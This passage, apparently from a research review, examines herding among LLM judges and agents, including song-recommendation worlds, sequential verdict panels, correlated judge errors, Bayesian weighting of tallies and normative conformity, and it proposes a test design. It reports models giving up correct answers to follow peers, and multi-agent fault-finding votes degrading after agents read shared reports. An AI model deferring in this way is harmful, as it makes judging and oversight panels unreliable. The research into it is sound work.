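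One of Hashemi and colleagues' three measures is divergence, which compares a song's share of the recommendations in a world (p) with its share when the same model saw no counts (q). They add up p × log(p/q) over all 48 songs, so the result is zero if the counts made no difference. With ranked lists, divergence averaged 1.19 across the 13 models. For comparison, if a model recommended all 48 songs equally often without counts, a world that divided its recommendations evenly among 15 of them would score about 1.16.

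Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds that used the same model. With ranked lists it was 2.4 percentage points, more than the 2.1% share that an average song receives. To make one world's recommendations match another's, you would have to move 57% of them to different songs, compared with 7% without counts.

To measure self-correction, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half, and checked whether the later half was closer to the ranking that agents produced without counts. For people in Music Lab, the correlation with that ranking rose in 15 of the 16 worlds, and with ranked lists it rose from 0.58 to 0.66 on average. For LLMs, it rose in some worlds and fell in others, and with ranked lists the average change was close to zero. The effects of early accidents among LLM agents therefore generally lasted,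 at least for the 720 turns observed.

#### The influence of the first 30 agents

The clearest sign that early leads lasted comes from the first 30 agents in each world, about 4% of its population. Hashemi and colleagues compared how well the choices of these 30 agents and the choices of agents who saw no counts predicted which songs would be popular. The table gives the correlation for each, where 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means no predictive value.

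| Population | Random order: no-count choices | Random order: first 30 | Ranked list: no-count choices | Ranked list: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Average of 5 reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Average of 8 other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
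| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Agents built from the same model have similar tastes, so early and late agents would partly agree even if nobody saw a count. If shared taste fully explained the agreement, the choices of 1,440 agents who saw no counts should predict popularity better than the choices of 30 agents. They did so only for GPT-5, and only when the songs were in random order. At the other extreme, Gemma 3 4B's ranked worlds kept almost exactly the order set by the first 30 agents, and that order had little to do with the model's choices without counts.

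Even the first 30 agents weren't independent, because the second could already see what the first had recommended. A panel of five judges falls within this early period, when a single vote changes the tally most.

#### LLMs compared with people

With ranked lists, the LLMs diverged from their independent choices about four times as much as people did, on average, and with songs in random order, about nine times as much. The gap depended heavily on the model. With ranked lists, GPT-5 diverged only slightly more than people did, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much.

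Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, herded much less than the others. With ranked lists, the non-reasoning models diverged 3.2 times as far. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people. Models with higher scores on a general benchmark also tended to diverge less (rank correlation −0.85 with ranked lists and −0.55 with random order, the latter narrowly missing statistical significance). Most of the high scorers were also reasoning models, so it isn't possible to tell from 13 models whether reasoning, general ability or something else in their training explains the difference.

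The comparison with people is rougher because people listened to music and could sample as many songs as they wanted, while LLMs read lyrics and had to choose exactly four. People also favoured songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, which most of the LLMs didn't do. Some of what looks like human herding with ranked lists may therefore come from a reluctance to scroll, and Hashemi and colleagues think they have probably understated the gap between people and LLMs.

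A population from a single model may also correct itself less because its agents are so alike. Human groups include followers and holdouts, and the holdouts keep giving later voters new information. Personas add some variety, but all 720 agents in a world share one model's tendency to follow the count. A panel of judges from several companies might have more holdouts, but Hashemi and colleagues didn't test mixed populations.

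### From songs to verdicts

In the song experiment, popularity affects which songs an agent reads as well as what it thinks of them. An agent chooses four songs from 48 knowing only the titles and counts, so a good song with a low count may go unread, and the agent can't recommend a song it hasn't picked. A judge comparing two answers reads both, so it will see the better answer whatever the tally is.

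Hashemi and colleagues tested part of this difference by letting agents read 12 songs instead of four. With ranked lists, average divergence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. But worlds still differed greatly. Matching one world's recommendations to another's would mean moving 48% of them, down from 57%. Agents still left 36 songs unread, so this doesn't show how much herding would remain if they read all 48.

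Following the count is also more reasonable for songs. The agent's task is to judge whether it would recommend a song to others, and a song's popularity is evidence of what others like. There is no right answer, so an agent that departs from its independent taste isn't necessarily making a mistake. In the leap-year example, four votes for B might be evidence about the rule, but a judge that knows the rule doesn't need them.

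Human experiments on questions with right answers suggest that this matters. Van de Rijt revisited Solomon Asch's studies from the 1950s, in which people judged which of three lines matched another in length. When everyone before them gave the same wrong answer, people repeated it 37% of the time. When one person had given the right answer, they repeated the wrong one 9% of the time. Both figures are far below the share of earlier speakers who were wrong, so in a longer sequence the error would soon have died out.

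The same was true of an experiment by Goeree and colleagues (2007), in which people guessed which of two urns a computer was drawing balls from, after seeing one ball and everyone's earlier guesses. Cascade theory predicts that people will eventually ignore their own ball, but they gave it enough weight that leads for the wrong urn shrank. Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the better option eventually led in every trial. By "better" he means the option that most people would choose without seeing a tally, which for a panel of judges isn't always the correct one.

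### Live votes on questions with right answers

In some recent experiments, LLMs influence each other on tasks where a verdict can be wrong. In all of them the models see more than a bare count, but the tasks are closer to judging than recommending songs is.

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, had four agents consider the same invented credit application in turn. The agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each could read what earlier agents had written, and the last one made the decision. The researchers tested all 24 possible orders. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, the agents agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of earlier errors.

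All four agents ran on the same model and might have agreed anyway, so the effect of changing their order is better evidence. With the larger models, the approval rate differed by at least 14 percentage points between the lowest and highest orders. (Bajaj and colleagues give 14 points in one place and more than 21 in another.) It was lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. If the agents nearly always agreed in every order, each of them must have decided at least 14% of the applications differently in the two most different orders. The agents were therefore responding to what came before, though they may have found the earlier arguments convincing rather than deferring to a verdict.

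A 3-billion-parameter model agreed only about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of earlier errors. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that more capable models herd more, partly because they write more persuasive reasons. This conclusion seems to contradict the song results, but the two studies compare different ranges of models. Bajaj and colleagues' large models are older and don't reason before answering. In the song experiment, Qwen3-Next 80B, a non-reasoning model of similar size, also herded strongly, and most of the resistance came from reasoning models. Some of the small model's apparent independence may be inconsistency, since a model that changes verdicts at random will sometimes correct an error.

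*POIROT* (2026) includes a test with newer models and a clear measure of accuracy. In one setting, twelve agents simulate an investment firm, and the researchers plant a fault in one of them. Each agent writes a report on its own conduct and that of its peers, then votes on which part of the system caused the failure. The agents see only their own report before voting in one condition, and read a summary of everyone's reports in another.

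Reading the other reports lowered the group's accuracy from 85% to 36% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and from 83% to 34% with GPT-OSS 120B. The sessions contained a harmless oddity, a data feed that reported financial results from the future, and most of the reports mentioned it. After reading them, many agents still accused the real culprit but also accused the analyst who had used the feed, so the analyst received as many votes as the culprit.

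Unanimous votes became more common in all nine combinations of model and setting in *POIROT*, but large losses in accuracy occurred only in the investment firm setting. In the other two settings, no single distraction attracted every agent's attention, and accuracy changed by no more than about 5 points. In one of these, reading the reports raised the share of exactly right individual votes from GPT-OSS 120B from 20% to 36%, while the group's accuracy barely changed. The votes repeated each other, as in the seven-voter example. However, *POIROT*'s agents all read the same reports before voting, so no agent's vote could influence the next one's.

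The early majority doesn't always win when verdicts are visible. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) formed groups of one strong model and two copies of a weaker one. The three spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, with every answer and reason visible, and the majority in the last round decided the group's answer. In a blind vote, the two copies would usually give the same answer and outvote the strong model. In debates where the strong and weak models started with different answers and one of those answers won, the strong model's answer won 80% of the time when that model spoke first and 59% when it spoke last.

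The order therefore mattered a great deal, but even a strong model facing two opposing answers won more often than not. Groups were right on 66.4% of the questions when the strong model spoke last and 68.8% when it spoke first, compared with 62.3% for it alone. The weak models could read its reasons and had three more rounds to change their answers. A judge in a sequential panel usually votes once, so a later judge that spots a mistake can't get the earlier ones to change their votes.

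Researchers may be able to predict how a live panel will behave without running it many times. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. Measurements of a single agent were enough to predict how far a post would spread, provided they covered both the number of accounts the agent followed and the fraction that had shared the post. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had shared, but was far more likely to share one that 20 of 100 had shared.

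A panel of five judges choosing between two answers can produce only 15 different tallies before its last vote, counting the empty one. A researcher could show each judge every tally it might face, measure how often the judge chooses each answer, and calculate from those rates how often the live panel would reach the wrong verdict. The calculation would have to treat each item separately, because an item that misleads the first judge is also more likely to mislead the second, even if the second never sees the tally.

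## How can herding be told apart from sound learning?

Sound learning and deference can produce the same verdict. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know how much the tally should have changed the judge's opinion, which depends on how much evidence the tally contains.

The odds calculation for judge 3 in the leap-year panel applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The same calculation works for any tally when judges are right 70% of the time. A judge who favours A and sees three independent votes for B should put the odds on B at (7/3)³ × 3/7, or about 5.4 to 1. That is a probability of 84%, so the judge should switch to B.

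If judges 2 and 3 copied judge 1, the three votes carry only as much information as one, and the figure is 50%. In general, if a unanimous tally carries as much information as m independent votes, the odds on B are (7/3)^(m−1), where m is the effective number of votes and can be a fraction.

A high flip rate therefore doesn't prove deference. If a hundred judges each had a 70% reliable reading in favour of A and saw three independent votes for B, all hundred should switch. If the three votes were copies of a single vote, no judge would have a reason to switch.

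### What a tally is worth in practice

Kohli measured the effective number of votes for a blind panel of nine LLM judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the three main datasets, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose which of two hypotheses was the better explanation. A hundred people had labelled every item, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of them.

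For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated how strongly their errors were correlated over 1,000 items. A correlation of 0 means that they fail on the same items no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always fail together. If φ is the average correlation and k is the number of judges, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On the first dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. On the other two datasets they were equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48. Kohli also tested the judges on RewardBench, where they pick the better of two chatbot answers. That task is the closest of the four to a panel's usual work, and on it the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 votes.

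Adding judges would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.39 the formula gives at most 2.6, however large the panel. Rewording the prompt made no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the errors overlap slightly more. Mixing models from different companies didn't help much either. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more overlap among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models, so a panel of the stronger models released since then may be no more independent.

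The table applies these figures to a judge whose own reading is right 70% of the time and disagrees with a unanimous tally. It gives the probability that the judge should assign to the leading answer.

| Tally against the judge | Votes independent | Votes overlap as on Kohli's first dataset | Votes all copies of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2–0 | 70% | 59% | 50% |
| 3–0 | 84% | 64% | 50% |
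| 4–0 | 93% | 67% | 50% |
| 8–0 | 99.7% | 72% | 50% |

An 8–0 tally would be near certain proof of the leading verdict if the votes were independent. If the tally provides only as much evidence as two independent votes, the judge should be about 70% sure of the leading verdict, no surer than it was of its own reading before it saw the tally.

The middle column is an approximation, because Kohli's formula measures average overlap, not the weight of a particular tally. But Kohli also reports how often the majority was right at each level of disagreement, which allows a direct check. These are the figures for the first dataset, excluding items on which the nine judges used all three labels.

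| Split of the nine votes | Items | Majority right | Expected if judges erred independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 91% | 100% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 79% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 63% | 99% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 65% | 94% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 47% | 72% |

The 8–1 row corresponds to a judge who disagrees with an 8–0 tally. The eight were right 79% of the time, so the dissenter should usually have deferred, but with far less confidence than eight independent votes would justify. With three labels and judges this accurate, a leader with two independent votes against one would be right about 77% of the time, so the eight votes provided about as much evidence as two independent ones, as the formula predicts.

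People disagreed a lot on a third of Kohli's items, and a judge that departs from a narrow human majority hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Clearer items would improve the record of the panel's majority but wouldn't necessarily make the judges more independent, since the overlap was just as large on RewardBench, where the panel was right 93% of the time.

A panel made of repeated runs of one model provides even less independent evidence. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested such panels on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. Errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By Kohli's formula, five runs of a Qwen3 judge are equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes, and five runs of a MiniMax judge to about 1.3.

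Yang and colleagues illustrate this with the smallest Qwen3 model, whose accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is a poor example because a judge that is right less than half the time shouldn't gain from majority voting even if its errors are independent. Their wider comparison is more convincing. For juries of repeated runs, predictions that assumed independence missed the true accuracy by a median of 8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9 on a second dataset, while a formula that includes the measured correlation missed by less than 1. Juries of different models were also less accurate than independence predicts.

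Overlap in judges' errors matters most for rare, unanimous mistakes. In *JuryProbe*, panels of three small judges unanimously accepted claims with a wrong number about 3 times as often as independent judges would, and claims with a wrong name 18 times as often.

All of these judges voted blind. When judges vote in sequence and can see the tally, copying reduces the effective number of votes further. If judges 3 to 8 copied the first two, an 8–0 tally would be worth only two votes, even if all eight would have made independent errors voting blind.

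### Can LLMs discount votes that overlap?

Some models can account for overlap between votes if the prompt states how large it is. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt explained how the reports were generated and how closely reports from the same source were linked, which was enough to calculate the exact probability that the answer was yes.

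The researchers then worked out how many independent reports each model treated three agreeing reports from one source as being worth.

| Correlation between reports from one source | Correct weight | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 | about 1 | 2.91 |

Opus 5.5 and Sol were almost exactly right. Haiku 5.5 treated three copies as nearly three separate reports. A fourth model, GPT-6 Luna, had the opposite problem and stayed close to the starting probability whatever the reports said. Opus 5.5 and Sol reasoned before answering, while the other two had reasoning switched off, which may explain much of the gap. (The correct weights are also a little below those from Kohli's formula, which gives 1.88 for a correlation of 0.3, so the middle column of the earlier table may be slightly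 too generous to the tally.)

Shao and colleagues also tried telling the models to count each source only once. This helped Haiku 5.5 when the reports were copies, but it made Haiku 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because the models threw away good evidence. A judge that follows such an instruction perfectly can therefore be further from the right probability than one that ignores it.

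The task resembles a textbook exercise, and models apply the same discount less reliably to ordinary text. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), LLM judges read news reports, in some cases with a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The note made no significant difference to two of the models, phi4 and Llama 3.2. It affected a third model when the reports were identical but not when their wording differed.

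A judge that treats a 4–0 tally as four independent votes may therefore be reasoning well from what it knows. Judges in a typical panel aren't told whether the earlier judges saw each other's votes. They also aren't told how often those judges make the same mistakes, which only someone who has measured the panel could tell them.

### Too stubborn, or too easily led?

Two studies of how LLMs weigh other people's choices against their own information seem to contradict each other.

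In *Steering the Herd* (2025), Arghal, He and colleagues had LLM agents decide one after another whether to buy a new car that might be good or bad. Each agent saw the earlier agents' decisions and received its own message about the car. Agents changed their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires when the message agreed with what they already believed, and more than it requires when the message conflicted.

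These agents were therefore slower to start a cascade than the 1992 models predict. With messages that are right 70% of the time, a Bayesian agent ignores its own message once it is more than 70% sure which kind of car is on offer, but the LLM agents needed to be surer than that. In a sequential panel, judges like these would keep voting on their own evidence for longer when one verdict was ahead, so their votes would keep giving later judges new information.

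The evidence comes from one model, EXAONE Deep 32B, and the messages were advertisements tailored to each buyer. The agent prompt published by Arghal and colleagues includes the message but not its reliability, so agents had to guess how reliable it was. Tailored text may easily seem like stronger evidence than it is when it appears beside a bare list of decisions to buy or not.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found that four small open models readily gave up their own answers. The models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answers of six invented peers, without reasons, and answered again. They abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were split, and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Six correct peers had less effect, raising the share of wrong answers the models corrected from 32.7% with a split group to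 51.5%.

By Bayes' rule, we would expect the opposite, because a model is usually less sure of an answer that turns out to be wrong, so peers should find it easier to change. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are also harder, and that a bare letter doesn't help it work out why another answer is right.

The comparison with the split group also makes right peers look less influential than they were. In that group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer was already leading. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 98% of its mistakes when all six peers were right and abandoned 96% of its right answers when all six gave the same wrong one. But it corrected 56% of its mistakes even with the split group, so six right peers added only 43 percentage points, while six wrong ones added 91. The other three models do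 seem easier to mislead than to correct, even without subtracting the split-group results. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, gave up 80% of its right answers to unanimous wrong peers and only 59% of its wrong answers to unanimous right ones.

Results were more encouraging with real peers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), Hao, Wu and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer the same questions and then showed each copy what the others had chosen. They compared copies that had equal support from their peers. About 33% of the copies that began with a wrong answer and had at least one correct peer switched to the right answer, while about 24% of those that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. We would expect this difference from a model that is less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

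#### A possible explanation

The car buyers held on to their own information, while the small models gave theirs up. But both gave too much weight to whatever reached them last. The car buyers started with a belief and then received a message of their own, whereas the small models started with their own answer and then received other people's.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, provide some support for this reading. They measured the probability a model assigned to each answer before and after it received an outside answer, such as a calculator's output. Bayes' rule gives the earlier odds a weight of 1, but on arithmetic problems the nine models tested gave them a weight between 0.20 and 0.65.

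Suppose a model gives its earlier belief half the proper weight but weighs new evidence correctly. A car buyer starts with two independent decisions in favour of the car, each right 70% of the time, so should be 84% sure that the car is good. An unfavourable message that is also right 70% of the time should lower this to 70%, but the half-weight model falls to 50%. A favourable message that is equally reliable should raise it to 93%, but the half-weight model stays at 84%. Arghal and colleagues observed both of these departures from Bayes' rule.

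Now suppose the same model is 70% sure of its own answer, A, and then sees two independent votes for B. It should end up 70% sure of B, but ends up 78% sure. The same rule makes the model update too little in the first case and too much in the second.

This is a conjecture, because nobody has tested the same model in both situations, and the two studies also differ in the models, the tasks and how vivid the new information was. If it is right, prompt layout matters a great deal. A judge that gives a solo verdict and then sees the tally would move too far toward the leader, while one that sees the tally before reading the two answers might not move far enough.

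Kawada and Kellis also found that models most readily accepted a wrong answer from outside when it was the kind of mistake they tended to make themselves. Judges on a panel whose errors overlap would keep producing mistakes of that kind. Experiments that use arbitrary wrong verdicts may therefore understate how persuasive a real panel's errors are.

### A test of a sequential panel

None of these experiments measures how much the tally shifts a judge's verdict in a sequential panel and compares that shift with how much the tally should count as evidence. The following is a proposed design for making that comparison.

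The researchers would first collect solo verdicts on items with known answers. Each judge would see every item several times, with the two answers in both orders, and give a probability as well as a verdict. This would show how accurate each judge is, how confident it is on each item, how often it contradicts itself and how much the judges' errors overlap. That overlap determines how informative a real tally from this panel would be.

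The same judges would then go through the items again with no tally, and once more with peers who all abstain, the control that Hu and Qu used. Without these controls, a study would attribute to the tally many changes that would have happened anyway. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reconsider without showing it any other answers, it changed 37% of its answers on questions where the five copies had disagreed. The wording of the second request also affects how many answers change. On another set of questions, asking the model to reconsider changed 17% of answers, while asking it to answer again changed 9%.

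The researchers next show judges tallies from 1–0 to 4–0, randomly choosing whether the right or wrong answer leads. Because the tally doesn't depend on the item, any extra movement toward the leader must come from the tally itself. Having each verdict lead in some trials also shows whether judges follow some verdicts more readily than others, such as "unsafe" over "safe". When comparing right leaders with wrong ones, the researchers should match items on how sure the judge was without a tally, to avoid the problem in Qu and colleagues' comparison.

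#### Changing what the votes are worth

An experiment could separate learning from deference by keeping the tally fixed and changing the explanation of how the votes came about. Suppose a judge is 70% sure of A and sees a 3–0 tally for B. The prompt could explain that tally in one of three ways.

| Explanation given to the judge | Probability it should put on B |
|---|---|
| Three judges, each right 70% of the time, voted blind and made independent errors | 84% |
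| The first judge voted blind and the other two copied its vote | 50% |
| A random draw produced the tally | 30% |

A sound learner's probability would fall from row to row, while a judge that deferred to the count would give much the same answer each time. But a poor result could also come from weak arithmetic, since Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three exact copies almost three times their proper weight even though the prompt explained how the reports arose. Each judge should first take an abstract test like the one Shao and colleagues designed. If a judge passes but still follows a random tally, weak arithmetic isn't the reason.

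A further condition would leave out the explanation, as most real prompts do, to show what the judge assumes about the votes. The researchers should also put the tally before the two answers in half the prompts and after them in the rest, to test the conjecture about what comes last.

#### Counts and reasons

Some judges would see only the count, and others would also see the earlier judges' written reasons. The second group should be assessed differently, by whether the judges become more accurate, because a judge can check reasons and may be right to change its mind after reading a single good one.

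Seeing peers' reasons does not guarantee that a model will change its answer for the better. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, models kept 487 answers when asked to reconsider and when shown their peers' choices, but switched to a peer's answer when the reasons were added. Of these switches, 30% corrected a mistake, 34% replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. A test for herding may not need to vary who supposedly gave the reasons. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports no detectable difference in how often models adopted a wrong message when it was attributed to a teammate, a tool or nobody, although one of its two datasets was very small.

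#### The quantity to estimate

The main result should be the change in a judge's verdict per vote of lead, compared with the Bayesian value. On the log-odds scale, where independent pieces of evidence add up, this is simple to write:

log-odds on the leader = log-odds when judging alone + b × lead.

For independent votes that are right 70% of the time, b should be the natural logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85. Dividing a judge's actual b by 0.85 gives the number of independent votes the judge treats each vote as worth. This number should be 1 if the votes are independent. If they overlap as much as Kohli found on the first dataset, it should be about 0.56 at 3–0 and 0.27 at 8–0, so the researchers should estimate b separately for each size of lead. They should also subtract any movement that occurs when the peers abstain.

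This calculation needs probabilities because a judge's verdicts can jump suddenly even when its belief changes smoothly. For example, a judge that always picks the likelier answer might never flip at 1–0 but flip every time at 2–0. Stated probabilities aren't always trustworthy, but researchers can check them against behaviour. Arghal and colleagues asked agents whether they would buy at various prices and found that their choices largely matched their stated beliefs.

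#### Live runs and sample size

The final stage would use real votes, adding each judge's verdict to the tally the next judge sees. The panel would judge each item many times, in a new random order each time, much as Hashemi and colleagues ran parallel worlds for each model. Comparing the results with the majority verdict of the same judges voting blind would show whether following the tally made the panel more or less accurate. A judge could pass every earlier test and still belong to a panel that does worse with a tally, because sound learning by each member can leave the group with less information.

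Detecting small effects takes many items. Distinguishing a 10% flip rate from a 15% one takes about 690 items per condition, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Using the same items in every condition can reduce that number. Eight tallies with three explanations each, plus the two controls, make 26 conditions. At 690 items per condition, that is about 18,000 verdicts per judge, or 90,000 for a panel of five.

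That is affordable for short items. Shao and colleagues collected 57,600 answers from four commercial models for $99.45, although having a judge read two long answers would cost more. In the live stage, the precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many different items the panel judges. Extra votes don't make up for having too few items, because the five verdicts on an item influence one another and rerunning an item repeats many of the same mistakes.

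## What makes an LLM judge defer?

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons why people go along with a group. Under informational influence, people treat others' answers as evidence of what is true. Under normative influence, they go along to be accepted or to avoid a quarrel. Informational influence is sound learning when people give others' answers the right weight as evidence. Normative influence has nothing to do with evidence, so in a judge it would be a form of deference.

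An LLM judge may defer because it learned to write from the text of people who worried about losing their jobs or facing colleagues again, although neither applies to the judge itself. It may also defer because its developers trained it to give replies that users like, or simply because the prompt makes the majority's answer the natural continuation. Human voters have no real counterpart to these last two causes.

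### Fitting in

Researchers can test for normative influence by holding the evidence fixed and changing only the social consequences of a vote. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, told six models that they were in a meeting of 20 people, who had to decide by majority whether to display a banana or an apple. The prompt gave the model a private preference, such as the apple, and reported that several other people preferred the banana. One version said the ballot was secret, and another said everyone would see each person's name and vote. Making the ballot public adds no information about the fruit, so learning can't explain a difference in how the model votes between the two versions.

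Four of the six models switched more often when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot, but it switched much more often when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Five models followed the other people more when those people had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting, which gave the models a reason to trust them. Llama-3.1-8B didn't respond to this or any of the other changes.

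This is evidence that some models defer for reasons other than learning, but the test differs greatly from judging. The prompt supplied the preference that the models gave up, so they hadn't formed it themselves. There was also no right fruit, and deferring to colleagues on such a question does no harm. Bito and colleagues ran each prompt 120 times, but for most models they used a setting that removes nearly all randomness, so the repeats provide little evidence of how the models would vote on anything else.

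The models may also have been portraying a person at a meeting, who might well worry about a performance review. The result would still be relevant to panels, since a prompt that casts a judge as a review committee member encourages a similar portrayal. A better test would use the same one-sentence change on judges that had already given solo verdicts on items with known answers.

Bito and colleagues also found that the sentence about the named ballot and the sentence about better-informed people changed Llama-3.1-70B's internal state in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers. They suggest that the two kinds of conformity have different mechanisms, but two sentences with different meanings would probably have different effects inside the model anyway.

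### Whose votes they are

Group labels on the votes are another way to separate evidence from group loyalty. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open models on questions with one correct answer, from comparing line lengths to logic puzzles. Each model saw seven peers give the same wrong answer. When neither the model nor its peers had a group label, the model switched from its solo answer to theirs in 13.3% of trials. The table shows how often it switched when the prompt placed the peers in its own group or another one.

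| Groups in the prompt | Peers from the model's group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green, with no explanation | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and human participants | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

A peer's colour is unrelated to whether it is right, so a sound learner would treat blue and green peers alike. These models followed peers of their own colour about four times as often as peers of the other colour. Most of the gap comes from ignoring the other group, which helped here because the peers were always wrong. The models would presumably have ignored them even if they had been right.

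The results for model families are even harder to defend as learning. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer share more of their mistakes, so agreement from a model's own family should, if anything, count for less, but the models in these results gave it more weight. However, the other family was always GPT, so they may just give GPT less weight.

Human participants had about as much influence as peers with no label. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found that expertise matters much more than being human. They gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them that up to nine friends, experts or other LLMs had all given the same answer, which was right half the time. When nine sources were wrong about a reading-comprehension question, the models gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time if the sources were experts and 16.0% if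 they were LLMs. Friends had about the same influence as LLMs. Without any outside answers, the models got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong, so nine LLMs raised the error rate by about 5 percentage points and nine experts by about 25.

Following experts more readily may be reasonable rather than deferential, since real experts are usually right more often than friends and the models had no way of knowing that these ones were right only half the time. The label becomes a problem when it doesn't match the judge's accuracy. Soffer and colleagues, for example, found that models followed peers' wrong answers 19.6% of the time when the peers were described as "safety-aligned" and 6.2% of the time when they were described as not safety-aligned, although safety training has little to do with comparing lines. A panel that calls one of its judges a senior reviewer may likewise give that judge extra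 influence, whether or not that judge is more accurate.

A model's stated trust in a source doesn't reliably predict how much that source will influence it. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but more often bet on the algorithm when they had to choose between the two.

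### Confidence and plausibility

Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, measured GPT-4o mini's confidence in each option of a multiple-choice question, then told it what one other agent had answered. The model changed 48% of its answers when the other agent gave the model's second choice, and 29% when the agent gave the model's last choice. It changed its answer most often when its confidence in that answer was low and its confidence in the other agent's answer was already fairly high.

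Cho and colleagues describe this as a gap between the model's confidence in itself and its perceived confidence in its peer. But they measure perceived confidence as the probability the model assigned to the peer's answer before it knew about the peer. Bayes' rule therefore predicts this pattern, because weak evidence is enough to change the model's answer when it considers two answers almost equally likely. The 29% figure is harder to justify, since one unknown agent's answer is weak evidence for an option the model had ranked last. Opinion questions account for much of that figure, which was only 4% on a set of school science questions.

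Current models show a similar pattern. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to fill the gap in a sentence 100 times to see which words each used without prompting. The models then chose between pairs of words, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the word the model chose less often.

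| Alternative to the model's favourite word | Rise in choosing it, with ten others |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often used itself | 49 points |
| An unused word with nearly the same meaning | 30 points |
| An unused word with a partly similar meaning | 24 points |
| An unused word with a very different meaning | 0 points |

The models readily followed others when choosing between words they found acceptable, but never toward a word that would change the sentence's meaning. This suggests that a panel of current LLM judges would herd mainly on close calls. The large shifts don't show that these models would give up a correct verdict, because two near-synonyms can both be right.

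The models also differed. For words they already used, the average shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, though each figure comes from only eight questions.

### How many peers, and whether one dissents

In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's test, a single other participant shifted the model 22 points toward a word it already used. The shift grew until there were about five participants, then levelled off. A sound learner would behave roughly this way if it assumed that the votes overlapped, as Kohli found for real judges. The models could also be responding to the presence of a crowd rather than its exact size.

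Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested 11 models on 3,299 reasoning and language questions with six scripted peers. When all six peers were wrong, Llama-3.1-405B gave up 10% of the answers it had got right alone, GPT-4o 24% and Qwen2-7B 95%. GPT-4o's figure rose to 38% when the peers had been right in earlier rounds before giving a wrong answer. Part of that rise may be reasonable, because the peers' earlier correct answers were a reason to trust them.

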